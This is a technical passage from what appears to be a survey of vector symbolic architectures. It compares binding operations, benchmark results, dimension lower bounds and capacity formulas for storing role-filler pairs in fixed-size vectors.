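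Non-commutative bindings also make queries less convenient, because recovering B from AB takes a multiplication on the left, while recovering A takes one on the right. Patyk-Łońska and colleagues had this problem with their own non-commutative binding, and concluded that the binding works best when all questions are asked from one side or the sentences have a predetermined structure.

### Repeated roles

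With a self-inverse binding, a role that occurs twice cancels, because r ⊙ r ⊙ x = x. For example, in the list (a.(b.(c.d))), the role of a is r₀ and the role of c is r₀ ⊙ r₁ ⊙ r₁, which is also r₀, so unbinding the first item returns a + c. Repeated fillers also cancel, because any ±1 vector multiplied by itself gives a vector of ones, so "a cup beside a cup" and "a plate beside a plate" have the same code.

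Circular convolution can bind the same role repeatedly, though with extra noise if the role is not unitary. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, number the positions in a list by binding one vector to itself, so TWO is ONE ⊛ ONE and THREE is TWO ⊛ ONE. With a self-inverse binding, TWO would be the vector of ones and THREE would equal ONE. In Fourier form, each repetition adds the same angles, so multiplying the angles by 2.5 gives a position between 2 and 3. They use this to give objects continuous coordinates in a scene. Sparse block codes with blocks of length L return to the start after L repetitions, so a block of 16 elements supports 16 distinct positions. Permuting one copy of the role fixes self-inverse codes here too, since r ⊙ ρ(r) doesn't cancel.

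Cancellation can also be useful. Kanerva's best-known example is the question "What is the dollar of Mexico?" One vector describes the USA as name ⊙ USA + currency ⊙ dollar + capital ⊙ Washington, and a second describes Mexico in the same form. Multiplying the two vectors gives nine terms. In one of them, the two copies of "currency" cancel, leaving dollar ⊙ peso. Multiplying the whole product by "dollar" therefore gives "peso" plus eight noise terms. The result has a cosine of about 1/3 with "peso", which is high enough to pick it out of a codebook.

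This shortcut also seems to work with phase-based codes, although Schlegel and colleagues conclude that it requires a self-inverse binding and that with other codes we have to keep both country vectors and answer each query in two steps. We can reverse all the angles of the USA vector before binding it to the Mexico vector. The currency roles then cancel as before, and the product contains the peso bound to the inverse of the dollar. The resulting vector maps items from the USA to their Mexican counterparts, and reversing its angles gives the vector for the other direction.

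### Similar codes

Two similar fillers should have similar codes when bound to the same role. Binding with a ±1 role vector c preserves similarity exactly, because the inner product of c ⊙ x and c ⊙ y is the sum of cᵢ²xᵢyᵢ, and every cᵢ² is 1, so the sum equals x · y. Phases, block codes, orthogonal matrices and unitary blocks also preserve similarity exactly, while circular convolution with ordinary roles preserves it approximately.

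Queries that use a role similar to the stored one, but not identical, are harder. If c, d and x are ±1 vectors, c ⊙ x and d ⊙ x have the inner product c · d, so a query for "monetary unit" still finds a filler stored under "currency" if the two role vectors are similar. A matrix binding has this property only if similar roles get similar matrices. Schlegel and colleagues pick each role's matrix by hashing the role vector to an arbitrary index, so even a slightly different role leads to an unrelated matrix.

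With all these bindings, a pair doesn't resemble its parts. Yeung and colleagues require the similarity between a bound vector and either input to approach 0 as the dimension grows, so that a system doesn't confuse a pair with one of its members. But a search for codes similar to "cup" then misses colour ⊙ red + object ⊙ cup. One remedy is to add the plain vector for "cup" to the sum, which takes up some of its capacity. An older binding for sparse binary vectors, context-dependent thinning, merges the two vectors with a logical OR and then deletes some of the 1s, so the pair does resemble both members. Schlegel and colleagues left it out of their tests of unbinding because it has no unbinding operation. To recover the members, a system has to search the codebook for similar vectors, one level of the structure at a time.

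### Side-by-side tests

Schlegel and colleagues compared ten codes on the same task. For each code, they drew a codebook of 1,000 random vectors, bound k pairs of them, added the pairs, and tried to recover both members of each pair. They tested k from 2 to 50 and vectors of up to 1,156 elements, averaging over ten runs. To isolate the effect of binding, they also added k single vectors without binding them. The table gives the number of elements needed to recover 15 items reliably.

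| Code | 15 single vectors | 15 bound pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | 330 | 340 |
| ±1 vectors, integer sums | 470 | 490 |
| Circular convolution | 510 | 520 |
| Vector-derived matrix | 510 | 550 |
| Orthogonal matrix | 510 | 570 |
| XOR, majority rule | 750 | 750 |
| ±1 vectors, thresholded sums | 790 | 780 |
| Sparse blocks | 320 | 410 |
| Sparse vectors, whole-vector shift | 320 | 570 |

Binding contributes little to the differences among the dense codes, which come mostly from how each code stores a sum. When we add k random ±1 vectors of n elements and compare the total with one of them, the signal-to-noise ratio is √(n/k). Keeping only the sign of each total multiplies this ratio by √(2/π), so a thresholded code needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many elements. A phase code has two real numbers per element while it adds, which doubles the squared ratio. Discarding the magnitudes afterwards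 multiplies the squared ratio by π/4, so a phase code needs about 0.64 times as many elements as a real-valued code. The codes that keep real sums need 470 to 510 elements, so we expect 740 to 800 for thresholded codes and 300 to 325 for phase codes, close to the measured values.

The number of elements is a poor measure of memory, as Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge. Each of the XOR code's 750 elements is a single bit, so 340 phase angles take less memory only if each angle is stored in at most two bits.

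Another problem with orthogonal matrices and whole-vector shifts is that some retrievals failed even with long vectors. Both implementations hash the role vector to choose a shift. If the hash spreads evenly over 570 shifts, there is about a one in six chance that at least two of 15 roles get the same shift, and the code can't separate the fillers of roles that share one. This may explain the failures, which would then come from the implementation rather than from matrix binding itself.

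Approximate inverses lose more of the original vector in deeper structures, while exact inverses avoid this loss. In a second test, Schlegel and colleagues bound a vector of 1,024 elements to up to 40 random vectors in turn and then unbound them all. Vector-derived binding kept a higher similarity to the original than convolution did, however many vectors were bound. By a standard result on products of large random matrices, the expected squared length of the decoded vector grows to D + 1 after D levels of vector-derived binding, whereas convolution doubles it at each level. The cosine with the original is therefore about 1/√(D + 1) for vector-derived binding, or 0.41 at five levels, compared with 0.18 for convolution.

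A third test used the codes to recognise 21 languages from sequences of three letters, with 1,000 training sentences per language. Phases and both matrix bindings reached high accuracy with the shortest vectors, and convolution did clearly worse than vector-derived binding. The test encoded letter order with a cyclic shift, which convolution cannot use to tell "the" from "eth", so convolution's lower accuracy is probably due more to the permutation than to convolution itself.

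Patyk-Łońska and colleagues tested memory for similar statements, such as 2 × 3 = 6. They compared XOR codes, convolution and their own binding, the geometric product, at comparable data sizes. XOR codes and the geometric product did best, recognising well over 90% of the statements. The geometric product is not a closed binding in the form they used, since binding two vectors of n numbers gives a vector of 1 + n(n − 1)/2 numbers.

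More recent results also show an advantage for phases. In *Vector Field Transforms*, Chung, Ding and colleagues (2026) stored all the object-position pairs in a robot's memory in one vector. Retrieval was correct 20.3% of the time with ±1 vectors and 37.3% with phases. When they added time as a third factor, accuracy fell to 5.8% and 10.6%. Part of the gap comes from storage, because each complex element takes two numbers. They improved accuracy by giving each location its own vector instead of changing the binding. Accuracy rose to 100% without time and 74.8% with it, but the memory needed many more numbers. They implemented this version with ±1 vectors because writing an object to memory then takes only additions.

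All these tests except the language task used random vectors. *Sutra* (Leonhart, 2026) used the output vectors of four trained models, three for text and one for proteins. Each test bound k pairs from a list of 84 items, added the bound pairs, and looked up each filler after unbinding. The table shows the accuracy over ten trials, where guessing would give 1.2%.

| Model (dimension) | Orthogonal matrix, 8 pairs | Orthogonal matrix, 48 pairs | Elementwise product, 8 pairs | Elementwise product, 48 pairs |
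|---|---|---|---|---|
| nomic-embed-text (768) | 100% | 93.3% | 87.5% | 48.3% |
| all-minilm (384) | 100% | 42.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| mxbai-embed-large (1,024) | 100% | 72.1% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| ESM-2, proteins (320) | 100% | 44.2% | 28.7% | 4.2% |

Leonhart attributes the failures to trained vectors crowding into a narrow cone, which gives even unrelated items a high cosine. A random orthogonal matrix for each role scatters the crosstalk in random directions. But elementwise multiplication by a random ±1 vector is also an orthogonal map, and for the second-largest text vectors it takes 768 multiplications instead of 589,824. Random ±1 roles might have made the elementwise product work, so the results are stronger evidence for random roles than for full matrices.

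### Bindings that a network can train through

Learning vectors by gradient descent requires a gradient, which measures how a small change in each input affects the output. Majority rules and thresholds usually give a gradient of zero, because a small change to a sum rarely changes its sign. XOR codes therefore need a smooth substitute for them during training.

With an elementwise product of real numbers, the gradient for the filler is the role itself. Elements smaller than 1 shrink it at every level, and ten roles with elements of size 1/2 reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Dividing by the role undoes the binding exactly, but the gradient then contains 1/cᵢ², which is very large when cᵢ is close to zero. Vectors drawn from a normal distribution around zero always have some such elements. Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues (2025) use a binding of this kind, called Hadamard-derived linear binding,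 in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*, but their vectors start with elements near +μ or −μ instead of near zero. Their network classifies bags of items, such as patches of a medical image, as positive if at least one item is positive. They chose the binding because its requirements reduce to simple averages, which a network can learn to satisfy. The elements must have a mean of 0 and an average absolute value of μ (they used 1/2), and each vector must have a fixed length. An extra term in the training objective penalises deviations from all three requirements.

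Phases avoid the problem, since every element has magnitude 1 and the gradient keeps its length through any number of bindings. *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (Chung, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a model that predicts the result of moves on a 10 × 10 grid. The network learns phase vectors for the 100 squares and 4 moves, and predicts the next square by binding the current one to the move. After training on 80% of the combinations of square and move, it predicted 87.5% of the others correctly. Ordinary networks of three sizes got between 0% and 1.25% right, so they had learned only the examples they saw. Over 20 moves, the phase model's accuracy was 34.6%, and cleaning up every second step raised it to 61.4%.

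The grid suits a commutative binding, because going up and then left leads to the same square as going left and then up. A robot that turns and steps forward would need a binding that keeps order, because turning and then stepping leads to a different place than stepping and then turning.

Orthogonal and unitary matrices preserve the gradient's length as well, and they do keep order. But ordinary gradient steps don't keep a matrix orthogonal. Leonhart avoids this by fixing the matrices and training only the vectors, and a five-class classifier built this way went from 18.7% to 100% accuracy. Yeung and colleagues suggest relaxing the constraint. They show that binding with matrix blocks can reproduce the form of attention, the operation a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) uses to combine information from different words. They also report better language modelling than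 with a standard transformer. However, the conjugate transpose no longer unbinds the blocks exactly if they aren't unitary.

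## Why no fixed-size linear code recovers every pair exactly

When a fixed-size code adds several role-filler pairs together, the pairs interfere with each other, and a better binding cannot remove this crosstalk. A linear operation can recover every filler from the sum without error only if the code has at least one dimension for each combination of a role and a linearly independent filler. The proof takes a few lines of linear algebra, and any method that uses fewer dimensions must relax one of these conditions.

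### Counting the dimensions

Suppose a code has R roles and F linearly independent filler vectors, and meets four conditions:

- Addition: the code for a structure is the sum of the vectors for its pairs.
- Linear decoding: each role has a fixed matrix that turns the code for a structure into that role's filler.
- Free combination: every role can take every filler.
- Zero for empty roles: if a structure leaves a role empty, decoding that role gives the zero vector.

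Let B(f, r) be the vector for filler f in role r. There are R × F of these vectors, and they must be linearly independent. To see this, take any weighted sum of them that equals zero:

c₁₁ B(f₁, r₁) + c₂₁ B(f₂, r₁) + … + c_FR B(f_F, r_R) = 0

Applying the decoding matrix for r₁ to both sides makes the terms with other roles zero and turns the r₁ terms back into fillers, leaving c₁₁f₁ + c₂₁f₂ + … + c_F1 f_F = 0. Since the fillers are independent, all the weights for r₁ are zero. Repeating this with the other decoding matrices shows that the remaining weights are also zero, so the R × F pair vectors are independent. An n-dimensional space contains at most n independent vectors, so n ≥ R × F.

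The argument works for any B, including one that a large neural network computes. It also shows that Smolensky's code is as small as possible, because a tensor code with R independent roles in R dimensions and fillers in F dimensions has exactly R × F entries.

F is the number of independent directions among the filler vectors, so it can be much smaller than the vocabulary. If 50,000 words have vectors of 300 numbers, F is 300, and 20 roles need 6,000 dimensions. But in the usual fixed-size code, the fillers are random vectors of the same length n as the code. A codebook of n or more such vectors spans the whole space, so F = n and the code can recover fillers exactly for only one role.

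If some roles accept only certain fillers, such as verbs, the minimum code size is the sum of the numbers of independent fillers that each role accepts. If every structure fills every role, the decoder never has to handle an empty role, and the minimum falls to R(F − 1) + 1. With 20 roles and 300 independent fillers, that is 5,981 instead of 6,000. A network could reduce the size further by placing the pairs side by side instead of summing them, but then the code would grow with the number of pairs.

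### Every additive binding compresses a tensor product

Qiu (2023), in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing*, reaches a similar limit from a general fact of algebra, the universal property of the tensor product. It applies to bilinear bindings, which carry sums and multiples through, so that binding a role to f + g gives B(f, r) + B(g, r), and likewise for sums of roles. Let e_p be the one-hot vector with its 1 in place p. Writing f and r as sums of one-hot vectors gives

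B(f, r) = sum over all p and q of f_p r_q B(e_p, e_q)

B(f, r) depends on f and r only through the products f_p r_q, which are the entries of f ⊗ r. So B(f, r) = L(f ⊗ r) for some fixed linear map L. This map is unique because it must send each e_p ⊗ e_q to B(e_p, e_q). For circular convolution, L sums the entries of f ⊗ r along wrapped diagonals.

The code for a whole structure is then L(T), where L is the linear compression map and T is Smolensky's matrix. With vectors of 512 numbers, L sends a space of at least 261,632 dimensions to zero. Two structures have the same code whenever the difference between their matrices lies in that space. Qiu also proves that compression never makes new linear queries possible, because any linear query on L(T) can be run on T by applying L first.

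Qiu shows that if d orthonormal vectors can each serve as a filler or a role, recovering both members of every pair exactly takes at least d² dimensions, and any code that does this in exactly d² dimensions is the tensor code up to an invertible linear map. The direct proof gives the same bound under weaker assumptions, since it requires recovery of only the fillers and doesn't use orthogonality.

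Qiu proves that a code needs at least d^p dimensions to detect every ordered tuple of p items from a list of d with linear tests. Here, detecting a tuple means that a linear test on the code gives 1 if the structure is that tuple and 0 if it is any other. If a weighted sum of these tests were zero on every code, evaluating it on the code for one tuple would leave only that tuple's weight, so every weight must be zero. The d^p tests are therefore linearly independent, and a space of n dimensions allows at most n independent linear tests. For triples from a list of 1,000 items, the code needs at least a billion dimensions.

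Exact linear recognition needs more dimensions than exact recovery because the detection limit depends on the number of items rather than the number of independent directions. With 50,000 words, 300-dimensional word vectors and 20 roles, 6,000 dimensions are enough to recover every word vector, but testing for every pair of word and role takes a million. After recovery, a clean-up step must distinguish 50,000 words in 300 dimensions, which is possible only because the step is nonlinear.

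*Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (Hiratani and Sompolinsky, 2022) gives a lower limit on the error for any weights in L, when fillers and roles are random vectors of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Under a mild condition, if the decoded filler is correct on average, its mean squared error per element is at least kd/n plus a term that doesn't grow with the number of pairs k. For a code of the same size as its inputs (n = d), the error therefore grows at least as fast as k, while the filler's own variance is 1. Circular convolution has an error of k + 2/d, which is already close to the limit.

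The best binding found has an error of k − 3/4. An optimiser found it by adjusting the weights for a single pair. From random starting values, it settled each time on a pattern of 8 × 8 blocks that follow the multiplication rule of the octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. With three pairs this binding was still slightly better than convolution, but with many pairs the two did about equally well, as did a random L.

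### Independent vectors are enough

Unbinding can have zero error even when the roles are not orthogonal, although Qiu also states that zero error requires orthogonal vectors. In the first worked example, the roles are r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and their unbinding vectors, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), recover both fillers exactly.

The theorem requires unbinding to be linear in the cue as well as in the code, but this requirement doesn't exclude the example. The matrix

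G = [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 2.125]]

turns r₁ into (1, −0.75) and r₂ into (0, 1.25). We can therefore give the network the role vector r as its cue and compute T(Gr). The result is linear in both r and T, returns the right filler for each role, and is zero if the role is empty.

The error is in one step of the proof. We can split r₂ into 0.6r₁ and the remainder (0, 0.8), and use each part as a cue on the pair w ⊗ r₂. The first part returns zero, not the 0.6w used in the proof, because r₁ is the wrong cue for this pair. The remainder therefore returns all of w. G maps the remainder to (−0.6, 1.7), whose inner product with r₂ is −0.36 + 1.36 = 1.

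With bilinear bindings, exact recovery requires the roles to be linearly independent. If one role is a weighted sum of others, its pair with any filler is the same weighted sum of their pairs with that filler. A linear decoder that returns zero for the other roles' pairs therefore returns zero for this role's pairs too, and can't recover its fillers. The roles need to be orthogonal only when each role vector also serves as its own unbinding vector. The dimension count still holds because it doesn't depend on the angles between roles.

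The same distinction matters for language models, which many researchers assume store each feature of a text, such as its sentiment, as a direction in their activity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the vector that a feature adds to the activity from the probe vector that reads it. Each feature's vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probes, but it need not be orthogonal to their vectors. They construct a set in which all the feature vectors point in almost the same direction and the probes still read each feature accurately.

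### Exact codes that keep their size

With ±1 codes, multiplying c ⊙ x by c returns x exactly, in as many dimensions as x has. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the code contains only one pair and we know its role. If we unbind c ⊙ x with some other role d, we get d ⊙ c ⊙ x, which is another ±1 vector of the same length as x, not the zero vector that an empty role should give. As Qiu points out, this mismatched term does not shrink even when the roles are nearly orthogonal. When the code contains two pairs, unbinding the first therefore leaves the second as a full-length error.

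A closed binding can nevertheless be exact for sums. Take the four Walsh vectors of length 4, a standard set of orthogonal ±1 vectors:

- w₀ = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- w₁ = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- w₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- w₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)

The elementwise product of two Walsh vectors is also a Walsh vector, with w_a ⊙ w_b = w_(a XOR b), where XOR acts on the binary digits of the indices. For example, 1 is 01 and 2 is 10, so w₁ ⊙ w₂ = w₃. Suppose the roles are w₀ and w₁ and the fillers are w₀ and w₂. The four possible pairs then have the codes w₀, w₂, w₁ and w₃, which are orthogonal to one another.

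Suppose role w₀ has the filler w₂ and role w₁ has the filler w₀. The code is w₂ + w₁ = (2, 0, 0, −2). Multiplying it by w₀ changes nothing, and multiplying it by w₁ gives (2, 0, 0, 2). We then project each result onto the space of the fillers by replacing the first two numbers with their average and the last two with theirs. This gives (1, 1, −1, −1) = w₂ and (1, 1, 1, 1) = w₀, which are the correct fillers.

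The code has four dimensions, the minimum for two roles and two independent fillers. It works because the fillers occupy only half of the space, which leaves the other half for the second role. Qiu proved that no closed binding allows errorless unbinding, but the proof assumes that the items span the whole space, so the theorem doesn't apply here.

Nesting uses up the spare dimensions. Walsh vectors of length 2^b have indices of b binary digits. Fillers that span 128 dimensions take up seven of these digits, and a choice between left and right takes one more. Each further level needs its own digit, because w₁ ⊙ w₁ = w₀, so a repeated role would cancel. Leaves at depth 5 therefore need 12 digits, or vectors of 4,096 numbers, and leaves at depth 20 need 27 digits, or about 134 million numbers. These sizes equal that of the deepest level of a tensor code, 128 × 2^D, because in the proof each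 of the 2^D positions at depth D counts as a separate role.

### Allowing a little crosstalk

The dimension count drops sharply if the decoder may return small values instead of zero. Take 64 roles and 1,024 fillers, which give 65,536 possible pairs. Suppose the vector for each pair has length 1 and also serves as the test for that pair, and that the inner product of any two different pairs is at most ε in size. A theorem by Noga Alon, which appears in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025), gives the minimum number of dimensions for P pairs as P / (1 + ε²(P − 1)):

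| Largest crosstalk between two pairs | Dimensions needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 |
| 0.001 | 61,506 |
| 0.01 | 8,677 |
| 0.1 | 100 |

*Recursive Binding on a Budget* cites the Welch bound to show that some crosstalk is unavoidable once the pairs outnumber the dimensions. The bound gives the same formula for the average squared crosstalk.

These are minimums, and a working code needs more. Garg and colleagues give a sufficient construction, in which each feature (here, each pair) gets a random vector with elements ±1/√n. If the inner product of any two vectors is below μ, the total crosstalk in any test of a structure with k pairs is less than kμ. When μ is at most 1/(2k), a test therefore gives more than 1/2 for a pair that is present and less than 1/2 for any other pair. For three pairs out of 65,536, about 1,930 dimensions are enough to meet this condition with 99% probability.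 The same number is enough for elementwise binding of random ±1 roles and fillers, because the codes of any two different pairs have the same random overlap.

The guarantee covers every possible structure of k pairs, and the dimension it requires grows as k² log P. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding with small errors can't do much better, since the dimension must grow at least as k² log(P/k) / log k. Adding a bias and an activation function to each test doesn't significantly change this. Scaling up the code vector doesn't either, because it multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor, as *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out.

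### Decoders that use the vocabulary

A clean-up compares all the candidates and keeps the best, which no linear operation can do. *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing* (Raviv, 2024) proves when this comparison is certain to succeed. Its scheme generalises the Walsh example, using a set of ±1 vectors that is closed under the elementwise product. The set is split into one subset for roles and another for fillers, so that each vector in the full set is the product of exactly one role and one filler. The full set can have far more vectors than dimensions, in which case they are only nearly orthogonal.

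Unbinding a role that is present gives the right filler plus k − 1 other members of the set. If the cosine between any two different members is less than 1/(2k − 1), the right filler always scores higher than every other filler. The score also shows whether the role is empty. By Raviv's method, a random set of this kind with 64 roles and 1,024 fillers needs about 820 dimensions to have a 99% chance of guaranteeing the recovery of three pairs. Part of the saving over 1,930 dimensions comes from comparing candidates with one another instead of with a fixed threshold. The rest comes from closure: the product of any two members is also a member, so checking 65,536 vectors is enough, instead of two billion pairs of them.

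Even 820 numbers are many more than the information requires. Plate estimates that three pairs from 1,024 items take slightly less than 60 bits. The formula 2k log₂ m gives 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 bits, and ignoring the order of the three pairs saves log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A linear code that recovers every pair exactly, with 1,024 independent fillers and as many roles, needs 1,048,576 numbers for the same task.

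The gap is so large because a linear decoder that is exact for every structure with three pairs must also be exact for all weighted sums of those structures. These include sums of all the million or so pairs, each with an arbitrary weight, and specifying such a sum takes about a million independent numbers. A nonlinear decoder can use the fact that only a few pairs are present and that their weights are all 1.

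Compressed sensing uses the first of these facts. It recovers a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small number of weighted sums. Of all the lists that match the sums, it chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest total. The number of sums needed to recover k pairs out of P grows as k log(P/k) rather than k². This method decodes all the pairs together, whereas a linear decoder tests each one separately.

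Frady and colleagues used compressed sensing to show when an elementwise product loses no information. A list gives the amount of each vocabulary item present, and its dense vector is the sum of the codebook vectors weighted by those amounts. Each of the n entries in the elementwise product of two dense vectors is then a weighted sum of the entries in the tensor product of the two lists. If the lists have few nonzero entries, so does their tensor product, and a search can recover it from the elementwise product when n is large enough.

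In simulations with random codebooks, about 40 dimensions were enough to make each sparse list recoverable from its own dense vector, but the tensor product of two lists took about 140. The extra dimensions are necessary because the n sums use products of codebook vectors, which are less varied than independent random vectors. The figure of 140 is an estimate based on the worst case among 10,000 random lists for each of ten pairs of codebooks, and rarer failures are possible. Below the required dimension, recovery by search fails abruptly, while ordinary unbinding gets worse gradually.

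Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, measured how much information such decoders can extract. They combined methods from compressed sensing with interference cancellation, a communications engineering technique that subtracts the items already identified before looking for the rest. This raised the best known rate from 1.20 to 1.40 bits per dimension for small codebooks and from 0.60 to 1.26 for larger ones. At 1.26 bits per dimension, the 57 bits in three pairs would fit in about 46 numbers, although a code this short may not reach that rate.

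### Unlimited precision

With a finite vocabulary and perfect arithmetic, a single number can encode a whole string. For example, we can number the letters from 1 to 26 and multiply the first letter by 1, the second by 100 and the third by 10,000. The string "cab" becomes 3 + 100 + 20,000 = 20,103. This code is additive, and we recover each letter by reading off two digits, which is not a linear operation. But changing the total by 1, or 0.005%, turns the "c" into a "b" or a "d".

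According to *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011), the number of measurements needed per entry of a long list equals the proportion of entries that come from a continuous distribution. If all the entries come from a finite vocabulary, that proportion is zero, so the number of measurements can be a vanishing fraction of the list's length. *An algebraic perspective on integer sparse recovery* (2018) describes how to choose weights so that a single weighted sum of any list of integers is zero only if all the integers are zero. However, the sum's guaranteed distance from zero depends on the list and its length, so the precision required does too.

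Three pairs from 1,024 items contain 57 bits, too many for one standard 64-bit floating-point number, which keeps 53 significant bits. If a network's activities are accurate only to one part in 100, each carries at most about 6.6 bits, so the code needs at least nine activities.

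## How much a fixed-size vector can hold

Most users of fixed-size codes accept an occasional wrong answer. The number of dimensions they need grows in proportion to the number of stored pairs, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

### From crosstalk to an error rate

Take elementwise binding with random ±1 roles, and random fillers with elements ±1/√n, so that every filler has length 1. The code for k pairs is the sum of the products rⱼ ⊙ fⱼ. Multiplying it by r₁ gives

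y = f₁ + r₁ ⊙ r₂ ⊙ f₂ + … + r₁ ⊙ r_k ⊙ f_k

The first term is the filler we want. The other k − 1 terms are crosstalk, and each is a random-looking vector of length 1.

Clean-up compares y with every filler in the codebook. The right filler scores f₁ · f₁ = 1, plus k − 1 inner products between unrelated vectors. Each of these has mean 0 and variance 1/n, and the variances add, so the score has mean 1 and a standard deviation of √((k − 1)/n). A wrong filler's score is a sum of k such inner products, so it has mean 0 and a standard deviation of √(k/n). With 10 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the right filler scores about 1 and the wrong ones typically score within 0.1 of zero.

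An error happens when some wrong filler outscores the right one. The difference between the two scores has mean 1 and a variance just below 2k/n. It is close to normally distributed, and a normal variable falls x standard deviations below its mean with a probability of at most ½e^(−x²/2). One particular wrong filler therefore wins with a probability of at most ½e^(−n/4k). Since there are fewer than m wrong fillers, the error probability p satisfies

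p < (m/2) e^(−n/4k)

so n = 4k ln(m/2p) dimensions are enough. Only the ratio n/k matters, which is why twice as many pairs need twice as many dimensions. The vocabulary size is inside the logarithm because each wrong filler's chance of winning falls exponentially with n. For 99% accuracy, the formula gives 43 dimensions per pair with 1,024 fillers and 71 with a million.

The formula overestimates the error, because it counts a lookup several times if several wrong fillers beat the right one. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, avoid this by averaging over the right filler's score:

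probability of a correct answer = ∫ φ(h) Φ(h + s)^(m − 1) dh, with s = √(n/k)

Here φ is the normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable is below x. The integral has no closed form for m above 2. For 1,024 fillers and 99% accuracy, solving it numerically gives s = 5.74, or about 33 dimensions per pair, so 15 pairs need about 495 dimensions. Schlegel and colleagues needed 490 in their simulation with ±1 vectors and 1,000 items.

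The same theory covers many other codes, since it assumes only that the crosstalk behaves like independent noise. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) uses this to explain why many published codes have the same accuracy and a capacity of about 0.5 bits per neuron. At 33 dimensions per pair, each lookup yields nearly 10 bits, or 0.3 bits per dimension. Using fewer dimensions per pair increases the total information retrieved but makes errors more frequent.

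### Plate's formulas

Plate analysed a harder task for circular convolution. He assumed that we do not know which roles are in the code, so we have to test every item as a cue against every item as an answer. In his formulas, q is the probability of at least one mistake in this whole search. The vectors have independent random elements, and no vector appears twice in a code. He proved that the number of pairs is at least

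k > n / (16 ln(m²/q)) − 2

which means that n = 16(k + 2) ln(m²/q) dimensions are always enough. He also solved the underlying equation numerically, for 2 to 14 pairs and 100 to 10 billion items, and found that

n = 4.5(k + 0.7) ln(m/(30q⁴))

fits the solutions well.

For three pairs, 1,024 items and q = 0.01, the logarithm in the fitted formula is ln(3.4 × 10⁹) = 21.95, which gives n of about 365. The proven bound gives n = 1,477. The fit is the better guide, because adding up the normal tail probabilities of all the scores at n = 365 gives an error of about 0.012, close to q.

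The bound is four times too high because it fixes the threshold for accepting a pair at 0.5 and gives every score the variance of the noisiest ones, 2(k + 2)/n. The noisiest scores come from testing for an item paired with itself. The vector a ⊛ a has a squared length of about 2, so its score has about twice the crosstalk variance of the score for a ⊛ b.

The same three pairs need fewer dimensions if we know the roles:

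| Task, with a 1% chance of any error | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Elementwise ±1 binding, roles known | about 100 |
| Convolution with ordinary vectors, roles known | about 240 |
| Convolution, roles unknown (Plate's fit) | 365 |
| Convolution, roles unknown (Plate's bound) | 1,477 |

Convolution needs more dimensions than the elementwise product because unbinding with an ordinary role vector distorts the filler bound to it. This raises the variance of the right filler's score from (k − 1)/n to about (k + 5)/n, a large relative increase when k is 3 but a small one when k is 100.

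According to the fit, improving reliability by reducing q from 0.01 to 0.001 requires 153 more dimensions, while a vocabulary ten times larger requires only 38 more.

### Typical structures and all structures

These error rates are averages over random choices of vectors. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) instead look for one codebook that works for every set of up to s items. Like Garg and colleagues, they require the inner product of any two different codebook vectors to be below 1/(2s) in absolute value.

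For random ±1 codebooks, the chance that any two vectors overlap by more than μ is at most m²e^(−μ²n/2). Setting μ = 1/(2s) and allowing a failure probability of δ gives n = 8s² ln(m²/δ), which grows with the square of the set size s. With 1,024 items and δ = 0.01, sets of 3 need 1,330 dimensions and sets of 100 need about 1.5 million, whereas 3,300 are enough for 99% accuracy on a typical set of 100. The guarantee needs so many more dimensions because it has to cover even sets whose members all overlap in the same direction with the same item outside the set.

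In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) derive the dimensions needed to test membership in a set and to estimate how many members two sets share, for two versions of Gayler's ±1 scheme and two sparse binary codes. They relate these codes to Bloom filters, which store a set in a short string of bits and sometimes report an absent item as present. For ±1 vectors, the inner product of two sums estimates the size of the overlap, because every shared item adds 1. Each pair of different items adds noise with variance 1/n, so for two sets of 100 items in 10,000 dimensions, the estimate is off by about 1.

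Published capacities can be compared only if they use the same criterion. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) tested sums in the Semantic Pointer Architecture, a framework for brain models that binds by convolution. Under its stricter threshold, the simulation stored about 25, 50 and 100 items in 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions, or about 10 dimensions per item instead of 33. But the vocabulary was only twice as large as the set, so with 25 items in the sum, only 25 others had to be rejected. The weaker threshold, 2/√n, allowed about 50 items in 256 dimensions. It is only two standard deviations above chance, so about 23 in 1,000 unrelated items would pass.

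A fixed-size memory that receives items indefinitely has to forget old ones. In the network that Frady and colleagues analyzed in 2018, a fixed orthogonal matrix transforms the state before each new item arrives, which marks the older items by their age. If the network also multiplies the state by a factor λ slightly below 1, an item that is K steps old has weight λᴷ, and the noise variance levels off at 1/(n(1 − λ²)), where n is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and 1,024 symbols, a network that starts empty can hold about 300 items at 99% accuracy. With the best λ, about 0.9955, a network that receives items indefinitely can recall the last 111 with at least that accuracy. In general, the best λ preserves 1/e of the capacity, so the number of items the network can recall still grows in proportion to n.

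The 2018 paper also replaces the usual readout with a Wiener filter, the linear readout with the smallest average error. The filter removes much of the crosstalk when the number of positions times the number of symbols is at most about n. The vectors for all position-symbol pairs can then be linearly independent, so the filter comes close to exact linear decoding, which is impossible with more than n pairs.

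### The codebook behind every lookup

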